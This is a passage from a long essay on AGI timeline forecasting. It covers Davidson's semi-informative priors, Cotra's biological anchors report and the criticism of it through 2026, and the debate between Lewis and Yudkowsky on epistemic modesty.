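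His headline figure is higher, at about 8 percent by 2036 (with a range from 1 to 18 percent) and about 20 percent by 2100. He also runs the calculation with trials defined by growth in the total work AI researchers have done, or in the computing power used for the largest systems. Because both were growing fast, many trials fall in the years before 2036, and his central results are 8 and 15 percent respectively. The headline figure combines all three versions and gives a tenth of the initial weight to AGI being impossible.

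The table uses the simple version to show how much the 64 failures matter for different choices of f.

| First-trial probability f | Even odds of AGI within | Chance of AGI in the first 16 years | Chance in the 16 years after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 year | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The top row is Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who knows nothing about a trial except its past results. Applied to AGI in 1956, it would have given a 91 percent chance of success within ten years. Davidson lowers f because people know that ambitious research rarely succeeds at once.

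The table also shows a weakness in a common argument for long timelines, that researchers have failed for decades and so will probably keep failing. Decades of failure are strong evidence only against an expectation of quick success. With f at 1/300, the 64 failures lower the 16-year chance by less than one percentage point. To get a chance below 1 percent by 2036, a forecaster needs an f of about 1/1500, which means thinking in 1956 that AGI would probably take more than 1,500 years. The failures since 1956 do not justify that view, though some people may have good grounds for it.

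### Exchangeability

The formula uses only the number of failures. This is legitimate if the trials are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same outcomes is equally probable. With f at 1/300, for example, the probability of a failure followed by a success is 299/300 × 1/301, which equals the probability of a success followed by a failure, 1/300 × 299/301. Yudkowsky's barrel of similar balls meets this condition, since it doesn't matter which ball came out first.

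Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the report, describes each calendar year as a trial with a constant probability of success. Each year without AGI can then only lower the estimated chance for the next year, so the first year of effort is the most likely one for AGI to arrive. Davidson acknowledges that this is unrealistic and that AGI was more likely to appear in 1970 than in 1957.

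The problem with treating AGI as a repeated trial is that research accumulates. A losing lottery ticket doesn't improve the odds of the next one, but a year of research leaves behind programs, chips and ideas that later researchers can use. Suppose that three processes have each run for 64 years without success. The first is a lottery with a 1 in 300 chance of winning each year. The others are projects that complete one step a year, one with 70 steps and the other with 500. Over the next 16 years, the lottery has about a 5 percent chance of paying out, the 70-step project is certain to finish and the 500-step project is certain not to. All three have the same record of 64 failures, so a forecaster who sees only the record can't tell which process produced it.

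A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the prior "useless". The commenter doubted that there was any clear-cut "first trial" and denied that its probability had anything to do with the success of all later ones.

The worry about what counts as a first trial has a good answer. Davidson chooses f to match a judgment about a span of decades, such as a 25 percent chance of AGI in the first century of effort. Someone who counts in months will use a smaller f to match the same judgment and get almost the same forecast. This resolves the worry about the length of a trial, but it gives no reason to think that the chance of success in 1957 should determine the chance in 2021.

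### A year of great progress and a year of none

Suppose researchers build a system in one year that can do half the work previously beyond machines, and in another year they achieve nothing. Neither year produces AGI, so each adds one to n. Either year, coming directly after the first 64 failures, would have lowered the annual chance of AGI from 1 in 364 to 1 in 365. This seems plainly wrong, since the first year should make AGI look closer.

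The versions that count effort do distinguish between years, but awkwardly. When a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total research done so far, a year in which the total doubles contains about 70 trials. If that year ends without AGI, all 70 count as failures, however much the researchers learned. A year without research contains no trials and doesn't change the odds that the next trial succeeds. Fast growth can still raise the forecast probability of AGI if it seems likely to continue, because more trials then lie ahead. But Davidson acknowledges that an influx of researchers is also a sign that earlier research went well, and none of his versions accounts for this.

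In 2021, Davidson calculated that his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 should fall from 8.0 to 4.6 percent if there was still no AGI by the end of 2025. ChatGPT and the wave of investment that followed it came between those dates. He could calculate the new figure in advance because, apart from changes in the growth of research and computing, no development short of AGI could affect it. In the simple version, the chance falls from 4.2 to 2.9 percent, almost entirely because 11 years remain instead of 16.

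### How Davidson answers the objection

In response to this objection, Davidson suggests that a forecaster who thinks AGI was out of reach for the first ten years could start counting in 1966, though he concedes that the chance would have risen gradually rather than jumped that year. With f still at 1/300, the later start raises the simple forecast only from 4.2 to 4.3 percent.

He also tries models in which researchers must solve several problems to reach AGI. In one version, the problems are independent and each has its own unknown difficulty. The chance of finishing is tiny at first, rises for some decades and later declines, a pattern much more like that of a research project. To make the comparison fair, he keeps the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at about 25 percent. The forecast for 2036 is 5.4 percent with two problems and 6.9 percent with a hundred, compared with 4.2 percent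 in the simple model. When researchers must solve the problems in order, the effect is similar but somewhat stronger.

So making the model more realistic raises the forecast, though a sceptic may have hoped the objection would lower it. If AGI had little chance of arriving in the early decades, more of that 25 percent has to fall in the later ones. But this depends on not knowing how many steps remain, and these models leave open whether researchers have one problem left or ninety-nine.

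In an appendix to his report, Davidson supposes that each unsolved problem has f at 1/2 and has resisted 64 years of work. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20 percent if one problem remains, 4 percent if two remain, 0.8 percent if three remain and 0.03 percent if five remain. This assumes the problems are independent, which is extreme, as he says, because progress on one would probably help with another. Even so, knowing how many hard problems remain could matter far more than anything in the formula.

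The most general reply doesn't depend on trials. The formula implies a probability for every possible length of the effort to build AGI. With f at 1/300, it gives a 25 percent chance that AGI takes less than a century and a 50 percent chance that it takes less than three centuries. A forecaster can adopt this distribution directly, as her view of how hard AGI might be, without thinking that research works like a lottery. After 64 years without AGI, she will get the same 4.2 percent. Davidson expects that other reasonable distributions, given the same view of the difficulty, would change the result by less than a factor of two, though he says the argument isn't watertight.

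This is a good reply to the charge that the forecast depends on treating years as lottery tickets, but it also makes the missing evidence more important. If AGI takes some unknown amount of work, evidence of progress helps us estimate how much is left, whereas a losing lottery ticket is never evidence that its owner is close to winning.

Davidson's prior deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, how they compare with the brain and what AI researchers expect. He notes that some people regard this as the most important evidence. He intends forecasters to start with his figure and then consider whether the other evidence should raise or lower it. For example, he says AI systems in 2021 were still so far from AGI that the chance of it arriving in the next few years should be lower than the formula gives.

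A sceptic can reject this starting point, but needs another one to estimate the probability of AGI by 2036. Saying that AGI is not a repeated trial doesn't imply any particular probability. Sceptics who give one are also relying on a prior, and they usually don't explain where it came from.

### Reviewers and empiricists

Davidson published his report with replies to three academic reviews, one of them by Hanson. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them and make readers search. Readers of Davidson's report have many assumptions to find. The 8 percent depends on f, the starting year, the definition of a trial, forecasts of spending and hiring, and a set of weights that Davidson says he chose by intuition.

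The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser wrote another review together, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern wrote the third. Between them, they objected that the figures were too precise and that one probability distribution could not represent so much uncertainty. To address the second objection, a forecaster who can't choose between an f of 1/1000 and an f of 1/100 could report the whole interval from 1.5 to 8.9 percent instead of a single number. Halpern also thought the report was perhaps the most serious attempt yet to estimate when AGI would arrive.

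Some readers took all three reviews as reasons not to base decisions on the report. Others pointed out that complaints about precision do not show that the estimate is too high or too low. The second reading seems fairer to Hájek, Strasser and Halpern, but it isn't very reassuring for someone who must choose between acting on 1 percent and acting on 18 percent.

Empiricist critics have a more basic objection, drawn from David Hume, who held that people learn about causes and effects from experience and cannot work them out by reason alone. On this view, someone reasoning about AGI in isolation resembles Descartes in his meditations, and forecasters should be studying how AI systems behave in practice, which is the evidence Davidson excludes. They also think history depends on too many circumstances for anyone to predict it confidently, and they want forecasters to widen their error bars.

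Part of this complaint is mistaken. Davidson uses isolation to keep one body of evidence separate from another, and he doesn't recommend it as a way to study AI. His choice of f also draws on experience, including how long it took to reach 11 ambitious goals in science and technology (a median of 75 years). And wider error bars need not lower the forecast. Giving equal initial weight to an f of 1/100 and an f of 1/1000 yields a 4.4 percent chance of AGI by 2036, slightly above the result for 1/300.

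Predicting the future from experience also requires an assumption. In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky imagines a spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme who points out that every investor so far has received 144 percent of their money back after two years, and who dismisses any doubt about the next payout as mere theory. The payouts are not exchangeable, because each one uses up money that the scheme must replace by finding new investors. To see the danger, an investor has to think about what produces the payouts. Similarly, a forecaster can't learn much from a list of AI results, or of failures to build AGI, without some idea of what produces them.

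The empiricists have a stronger case on testing. Nobody can check a forecast for 2036 in advance, but Davidson proposes testing his method on older cases by listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and seeing whether it would have given well-calibrated probabilities for them. He leaves this to future research, so his report contains no evidence that the method works.

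### After the update

Once a forecaster updates on what researchers achieved in each of the 64 years, the count of failed years adds little, because she already knows that none of them produced AGI. If she lowered her estimate for the failures and then lowered it again because current systems fall short of AGI, she would count some of the same evidence twice. The error would be small with f at 1/300, since the failures hardly change the estimate, but large for someone who began with a high f.

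A similar problem affects the version based on computing power, which gives the highest central result. Someone isolated since 1956 would not know that computing power has been a main driver of progress in AI. Davidson says that this assumption gives his imaginary forecaster extra knowledge, and that one of the estimates he uses in this version is not strictly allowed. The 15 percent therefore already reflects some inside knowledge. A forecaster who starts from it and then raises her estimate because larger systems have worked so well is partly counting the same evidence twice.

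The objection has more force against the choice of f. That choice treats other technologies and problems as the trials, rather than years of AI research, so it depends on whether AGI is enough like them. Davidson uses four reference classes. He considers ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build the most relevant, but his list contains only successes, and he has to adjust for that by judgment. In the class of technologies that transformed work and society, he counts two members, and he allows that none may have had an impact comparable to AGI's. The best data are for mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, but he thinks this class is the least informative of the four.

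Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Changing f by that much in either direction gives a probability of AGI by 2036 between 1.6 and 8.9 percent. Exchangeability between years affects the result much less, so critics who concentrate on it are attacking one of the less important assumptions.

How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the evidence that comes next. Evidence that is twenty times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far would raise a 4 percent probability to nearly half. Ambiguous evidence would barely change the forecast. Epoch AI reviewed timeline models and rated Davidson's the best of those that take an outside view. It also found that outside-view models put AGI or transformative AI later than inside-view models do. To decide how far to move from an outside-view forecast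 towards an inside-view one, a forecaster has to estimate how much work is left, and she cannot infer that from the number of failed years.

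## The biological anchors forecast and its critics, 2020–2026

Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, based her forecast almost entirely on information about how AI works, all of which Davidson left out of his. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, then worked out when somebody could afford that much. Her median date was 2052. People call the report the biological anchors report because she took her estimates of the computation from brains, genomes and evolution.

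The biological anchors forecast is a good test of whether a causal model should outweigh comparisons with past cases, because its inputs can be examined. Cotra published them, critics disputed them at length in 2021, and by 2026 there was enough new data to check several of the inputs.

### From the brain to a date

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the calculation in *Biological Anchors* (2022). The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each one fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of one floating-point operation (FLOP, a single step of computer arithmetic), a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Cotra guessed that engineers would use computation somewhat less efficiently than nature does, so she multiplied that figure by ten.

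A supercomputer in Japan could already run at that speed, but nobody could afford the training, in which a computer adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called parameters, over an enormous number of examples. Cotra gave her brain-sized network 10¹⁵ parameters, about ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. From the computation used in earlier projects, she estimated that training it would take at least 10³⁰ FLOP.

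Training would take more computation if the system had to wait a long time to learn whether it had done well. A gambler at a slot machine finds out in a second, while someone who starts a company may wait ten years. Cotra didn't know how long this "horizon" would have to be for AGI, so she tried three lengths and added three estimates of other kinds.

| Anchor | Where the figure comes from | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
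|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP a second over the 10⁹ seconds of growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | Network with about as many parameters as the human genome, long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
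| Evolution | 10²⁰ animals at 10⁵ FLOP a second for 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 percent. Cotra left the rest for the possibility that every anchor is much too low, as Epoch AI explains. The lowest estimate is only about ten times the computation that went into GPT-3, and the highest is 10¹⁷ times the lowest. (The evolution anchor treats every animal as a nematode worm, because the others hardly change the total.)

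In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, then double in cost every two years and pass $100 billion before 2040. Combining the anchors gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

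Cotra had years of data on prices and spending, but the brain was her only past case for the amount of computation that AGI needs, so she relied on an analogy to estimate it.

### Two arguments against the method

Yudkowsky attacked the analogy in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), a long imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy and several earlier forecasters.

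He mainly argues that nobody has shown that AGI will need about as much computation as a brain uses, or as evolution used. The date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He points out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people find the computation comparison more plausible only because they know less about it.

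Yudkowsky adds that methods change. In 2007, the winning entry in a well-known machine learning contest averaged 107 separate models, because nobody yet had a standard way to get better results by putting all that computation into one network. A forecaster at the time could hardly have guessed what a 2020 training run would look like. He doubts that Cotra's figures will describe whatever method first produces AGI.

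Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress allowed for better methods, and Yudkowsky tested that estimate against history. At her rate, algorithms became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Yudkowsky thought it absurd that someone using the methods of 2006 could have matched the best systems of 2021 with fifty times as much computing power as those systems used.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra, had looked into this for chess. His figures, which Alexander reproduces, show that modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. But nobody could have made the 1995 software play at the level of 2015 by scaling it up. The gain from better algorithms is therefore modest for reaching an old level of performance but enormous for reaching a new one.

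Yudkowsky's second argument was about the record of such forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and expected strong AI to follow. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Ray Kurzweil did a similar calculation in 2001 and got 2023. In about 2006 someone online counted the operations in evolution and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a generalisation that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, which is close to Cotra's median of 32 years.

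This second argument is itself an outside view. It puts Cotra's forecast in a reference class of forecasts from biology and predicts that it will fail as the others did. Yudkowsky, who had complained in 2010 about people using outside views to end arguments, accepts that past failures justify only some initial scepticism. He says that Moravec's failure counts against Cotra because she makes nearly the same mistake. But then the reference class adds little, since the mistake would be enough to refute her, and Moravec's failure is weak evidence about her forecast if she didn't make it. The class is also tiny. When Yudkowsky wrote, the only dates in it that had passed were Moravec's and some that he had given himself as a teenager.

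The record doesn't support Yudkowsky's view that Cotra's estimate was too late, either, since Moravec expected AI too soon. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy complains that Yudkowsky can't call her estimate both uninformative and predictably too late, and he concedes that this is partly fair. He replies that the method tells us very little about the date, and that his own separate model, which isn't based on biology, happens to put AGI earlier.

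### Karnofsky on bounding the date

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied to both arguments in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He pointed out that Cotra had estimated the cost of one very inefficient way to build AGI, without assuming that AGI would come from the deep learning of 2020. She argued that by the time anyone can afford this method, somebody will probably have built AGI with it or with a cheaper one. On this reading, the calculation gives a rough latest date for AGI, and a new method could only bring it sooner.

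In a companion piece, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50 percent and could sympathise with estimates between 25 and 75 percent. He put the chance by 2100 at about two in three, with a range from one in three to 90 percent. For the chance by 2036, he said at least 10 percent and had little sympathy for estimates above 50 percent.

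Karnofsky's reply weakens but does not refute Yudkowsky's first argument. If evolution needed 10⁴¹ operations to produce human intelligence by blind search, it seems likely that people with that much computation could also produce it, even if they used the computation quite differently. The comparison with the brain's 20 watts of power also loses some force, since AI systems had been improving as developers used more computation, and nobody had found a similar pattern for electricity. But setting a latest date for AGI requires a method that would work, and by this point the two were disagreeing mainly about deep learning rather than biology. Yudkowsky thought a scaled-up GPT probably would not reach human intelligence, while Karnofsky thought something fairly close to a scaled-up GPT probably would.

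A latest date for AGI also doesn't rule out an early arrival. Cotra's anchors give no reason to think AGI won't arrive by 2036 through a method that needs less compute. Karnofsky says his case against shorter timelines rests mostly on the lack of strong arguments for them and on a burden of proof. Cotra recommended treating her distribution as a rough central estimate, because she thought the reasons for moving it earlier and later roughly balanced. Readers who took 2052 as her best guess were therefore reading her correctly.

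Karnofsky denies that Moravec's forecast was bad. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, as Karnofsky expected, then Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020 was much closer than the view of the many people who thought it was nowhere near. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky, who expected AGI even sooner than Karnofsky did, but it shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts that AGI is coming this century.

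Karnofsky is more convincing on Platt's law, the thirty-year rule. Moravec and Kurzweil both gave dates 22 years ahead. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a larger set of forecasts and found that it matched the rule fairly well only after he removed every prediction later than 2100. The median of the remaining forecasts was 25 years away.

### What the data showed by 2026

Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). In 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040, and by 2026, according to Alexander, most people in the debate gave dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He asked how her forecast could have been right about so much and still have been about twenty years too late.

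Progress since 2020 had come largely from bigger training runs in giant data centres, as Cotra expected, and her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. No new paradigm had replaced deep learning. The closest thing to one came in about 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation to work through each question, but Alexander doubts this explains much of the forecast's error. He also thinks the stranger anchors did little harm, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

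The big mistake was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that training would become about 30 percent more efficient each year. John Crox, who in 2025 published an assessment of a related model, used estimates from Epoch AI that put the gain at 200 percent a year, or a factor of three. Cotra had also ignored the fact that companies could let training runs go on for longer. Growth in computing power multiplied by growth in efficiency gives growth in "effective compute", and Alexander reports that this was 10.7-fold a year when Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. (He also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in computing power alone, so the expected figure may be a slip.)

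Crox assessed a model that Davidson published in 2023. It extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research, and its median was 2043. With Epoch's numbers, the median became 2030.

Cotra had taken her rate mainly from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of six image-recognition models, which found that the computation needed to match the best system of 2012 had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she thought researchers improve faster on narrow, well-defined tests than they would on the much broader abilities of a transformative system. A threefold gain each year means halving about every eight months, so even 16 months would have been much too slow. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold depending on whether the task is easy or hard, and matching the best image recogniser of 2012 had become easy.

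She acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. At the time, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model looked complicated but really depended on one or two inputs, chiefly Moore's law. He added, almost in passing, that its forecast for algorithms came from a single paper. Alexander thinks he was wrong about Moore's law but right that so much could depend on one input.

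### How one input can move the date by decades

A simple calculation shows why this input mattered so much. GPT-3's training run took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If AGI needs a run 10ᴺ times as large, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait from 2020 is N / log₁₀ g years.

Cotra assumes that, in the long run, prices and computing needs both halve every two and a half years and spending doubles every two, which makes g about 2.5. If algorithms instead improve threefold each year and her other assumptions stay the same, g rises to 5.6. The last column uses Epoch's numbers for everything.

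| Computation AGI needs (FLOP) | Cotra's long-run growth (2.5) | Faster algorithms only (5.6) | All of Epoch's figures (10.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2038 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10³³ | 2046 | 2033 | 2030 |
| 10³⁶ | 2053 | 2037 | 2033 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2066 | 2044 | 2037 |

This calculation leaves out a lot, including any limit on spending and the wide uncertainty around each anchor, so the dates are not forecasts. But changing the growth rate alone moves them by 9 to 22 years, while a thousandfold error in the computation required moves them by about eight years at the slowest growth rate and three at the fastest. Critics found the anchors much easier to mock, but an error in a growth rate moves the date more because it compounds.

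Alexander tried different inputs in 2022 and decided that they didn't make much difference. He changed the weights on the anchors, shortened the time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed to 18 months, slowed the fall in hardware prices and cut the money available. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But these changes pushed the median in opposite directions, which hid the effect of each one. He could have seen those effects more clearly by changing the inputs one at a time.

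Alexander quotes with approval a related criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Cotra used single values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve, though she was unsure of both. Giving each a range would have spread out the final distribution. She put less than a 10 percent chance on a date as early as the typical median of 2026.

### Disagreement with the review

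Some readers of Alexander's review doubt that one bad input explains the miss. They suspect that Cotra needed a date that sounded reasonable, and would have adjusted another input to get one if she had started with the right figure for algorithmic progress. They attribute this to the motivated reasoning that most people are prone to, not to dishonesty. They note that she listed about five reasons for moving to 2040 in 2022, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She also attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events, so the model already allowed shorter timelines. One forecaster who changed each input in her spreadsheet at the time to what he thought more accurate remembers getting a median of about 2030.

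Yudkowsky's complaint about "tunable underdetermined parameters" has some merit here. If careful people can get either 2030 or 2050 from the same spreadsheet, they may be starting with a date and choosing inputs to match it. The forecaster who got 2030 denies this and says working with the model changed his intuitions.

Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom in her estimate for algorithms, because there was almost no other evidence to use, and that her other inputs turned out about right. That is a good defence of those inputs, but it doesn't explain why later changes to other parts of the model moved the date so far. Social pressure is hard to rule out as an influence on any forecast. The timing is slight evidence against it here, since Cotra changed her mind before ChatGPT came out and before opinion shifted most.

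Others object that it is too early to call the forecast wrong, since AGI has not arrived and Cotra gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031. They also say that nobody in 2020 could have foreseen the investment that followed ChatGPT. Alexander answers the second objection well by pointing out that Cotra predicted the size of the largest training run of 2025 almost exactly. He grants that whether the forecast has failed is a judgment call. He compares her date with the opinions of 2026 and with a rerun of a closely related model, but AGI's arrival date can't be determined from either. If deep learning stalls, 2052 could still turn out to be too early.

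### Yudkowsky's own dates

Yudkowsky's early forecasts do worse on the same test. In 1999 he wrote that 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself beyond human level, and that a war would be fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He also had a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005", although he describes that date as a goal. He brings all this up himself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, and says that someone who was once wrong can still learn to argue better. By 2021 he avoided naming years because he feared that any probabilities he stated would be worse than his intuitions, but he admitted that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050".

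So far Yudkowsky looks right about the direction. He had argued that AGI would come sooner than Cotra's median, because either deep learning would pay off quickly or people would find something better in the meantime. In 2026, Alexander judged that deep learning was paying off quickly, which Yudkowsky had thought the less likely of the two. He had suspected that the GPT design would stop improving soon after GPT-3 and would never be much better than GPT-4. By early 2026, models could complete many tasks that take people hours, according to tests by the research organisation METR. Yudkowsky's guess has not strictly failed, because it was about the exact design and training methods of the time, and developers have changed both. But it was the main prediction he made from his view of the mechanism, and it has done poorly.

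It is also unclear how much better his timeline was, because he gave no probability distribution. If his median in 2021 was 2040, he gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by then, while interpolating between Cotra's published dates gives about 27 percent. He would then have given AGI by 2040 nearly twice the probability she did, and she would have given the alternative about one and a half times the probability he did. That is a small gap, given that he rejected her whole model. He once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously, and if 2030 was his real median, the gap was much larger.

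### Which way an outside view would have pushed

Someone who distrusted Cotra's model in 2020 and checked it against past cases would mostly have ended up with a later date. The AI forecasts that had come due by then had been too early. Davidson's prior gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2100, so averaging it with Cotra's figure of almost 80 percent for transformative AI would have lowered her figure sharply. Karnofsky made a smaller correction of this kind. Based on the evidence, he would normally have said 60 to 65 percent by 2060, but he said 50 because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof. If the opinions of 2026 are closer to the truth, all of these corrections move the forecasts in the wrong direction.

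Cotra's worst input, her estimate of algorithmic progress, also came from a small outside view. She started from the rates at which algorithms had improved in other areas. Besides the image-recognition study, she had figures for optimisation software, where solving times had halved every 13 months, and for six other fields, where the computation needed had halved every 13 to 36 months. She then adjusted for the ways in which AGI seemed different, much as Kahneman recommends. The reference class was misleading because the main study measured progress towards a level of performance that researchers had passed years earlier, whereas they have not yet reached AGI.

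Noticing this takes some understanding of why algorithms improve. Christiano's chess figures contained the clue, and Yudkowsky's test against history targeted this input. That test came closest of all the criticisms in his essay to the real fault, and he reached it by thinking about mechanism. The episode therefore supports giving a good causal model more weight than a loose analogy, but it also shows that one of the model's inputs can itself rest on an analogy.

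Cotra could also have used past cases to check how often a growth rate measured on six models in one field holds up in a different field. She would probably then have used a wide range of rates, which would have put more probability on both the early 2030s and the distant future without necessarily moving the median.

General doubt about a model gives no reason to prefer a later date. A character called Humbali in Yudkowsky's dialogue disagrees, arguing that Open Philanthropy's distribution is more spread out than Yudkowsky's, so anyone who might be wrong should move towards it. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away. That distribution is far more spread out than either of the other two, but it implies about 99 percent confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali admits would be overconfident.

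## Yudkowsky and Lewis on epistemic modesty, 2017

Other people's opinions can give a forecaster a reason to move her date in a particular direction, which general doubt about her model does not. If most people who have studied the question expect AGI later than she does, she may conclude that she is probably mistaken and move her date towards theirs, even though she can't find anything wrong with her model. People who advocate largely deferring to others' views call this epistemic modesty.

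*In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), by Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, argues for a strong version of epistemic modesty. Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book published the same year. Neither work is mainly about AI. But advice to take the outside view of AGI is often advice to defer to somebody, and Yudkowsky's book argues in detail that such advice is false modesty.

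### What the modest position is

Lewis holds that on almost any question your credence, meaning how probable you think a claim is, should follow the balance of opinion among your epistemic peers and superiors. A peer matches you on everything that affects how accurate a person's beliefs are likely to be, such as judgment, knowledge and time spent on the question, and a superior does better. Lewis gives your own conviction no more weight than any one peer's. As a rough procedure, he suggests finding the most plausible group of experts and adopting their answer if they agree, or having little confidence in any answer if they don't.

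Lewis's version of modesty leaves room for independent thinking. He separates a person's credence "by my lights" from her credence "all things considered". Many forecasters call the first an independent impression, meaning what she would believe before taking account of others' views. Suppose a forecaster's own model gives a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040, and three people she regards as peers each give 20 percent. Her independent impression is 60 percent. If she gives all four views the same weight, her all-things-considered belief is 30 percent, and she should bet on that figure.

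A forecaster can take an outside view without being modest, because an independent impression can itself come from an outside view. Lewis tends to conflate outside views with modesty. He imagines persuading his mother not to bet against Google's shares, and he counts three arguments as modest: she would be betting against hedge funds, day traders have a poor record, and her whole family disagrees. Only the last appeals directly to what other people think of her plan. Davidson used base rates for ambitious technologies without deferring to anyone's opinion about AGI, and Hanson relied on his own reading of economic history, not on a survey of economists.

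### Lewis's arguments

Lewis begins with two perfect peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have told each other all their reasons, and Adam still puts the chance at 0.8 while Beatrice puts it at 0.4. A third person, Oliver, knows nothing about trees, but he knows both answers and that the two are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either, so he should say 0.6. If they argued over 10,000 trees, he would do better by averaging their answers every time than by siding with one of them. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so Lewis thinks they should say 0.6 too.

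Adam might object that he has looked at the leaves and Oliver has not. Lewis answers that Adam already used the leaves to reach 0.8. If Adam starts from 0.6 and moves back towards 0.8 because the leaves seem convincing, he counts them twice.

The next argument compares people to cheap thermometers. One reading may be well off, but the average of many is usually close, as when a crowd guesses the number of sweets in a jar. If the guesses scatter around the true value, the average of 10 has about a third of the typical error of one guess, and the average of 100 has a tenth. More accurate people should get more weight. Lewis compares an amateur among experts to a sundial next to an atomic clock, because the sundial's reading adds practically nothing once you know the clock's.

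Lewis also considers the reasons people give for making an exception of themselves. Someone who has taken one economics course may think that a simple argument refutes the case for the minimum wage. But professional economists know that argument too, and a panel of 38 of them was about evenly divided on whether a minimum wage costs low-skilled workers their jobs. They probably know something the student doesn't. Someone with a new argument is in a better position, but he thinks she should predict how much it would change the experts' views, then publish it and see. If their views barely change, the argument was probably weaker than she thought.

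People who trust their own judgment can list many mavericks who turned out to be right. In his last argument, Lewis replies that modesty only has to do better on balance, and he believes that mavericks are wrong far more often. He thinks that even people with a reputation for being right against the consensus beat chance but are not right most of the time, and that some of them may only have been lucky. When such a person attacks a consensus, he would lower his confidence in it but not adopt the attacker's view. This part of his case most needs data, but he gives no count of contrarian claims and how they turned out, a gap also found in the 2010 argument over failed prophecies.

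### Peer disagreement in philosophy

Much of the argument about the oak tree comes from philosophers, who had been discussing such cases for about a decade. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become about as confident in $45 as in $43, rather than settle on $44, which neither friend thinks is right. He also holds that they should set aside the disputed calculations when deciding how far to trust each other. Otherwise each could treat the disagreement as proof that the other had made a mistake.

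Adam Elga defended a similar position, the equal weight view. Elga defines a peer as someone you would have thought as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed. He allows that this condition often fails in politics and ethics. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about dozens of related questions, so neither had much reason beforehand to expect the other to be equally reliable.

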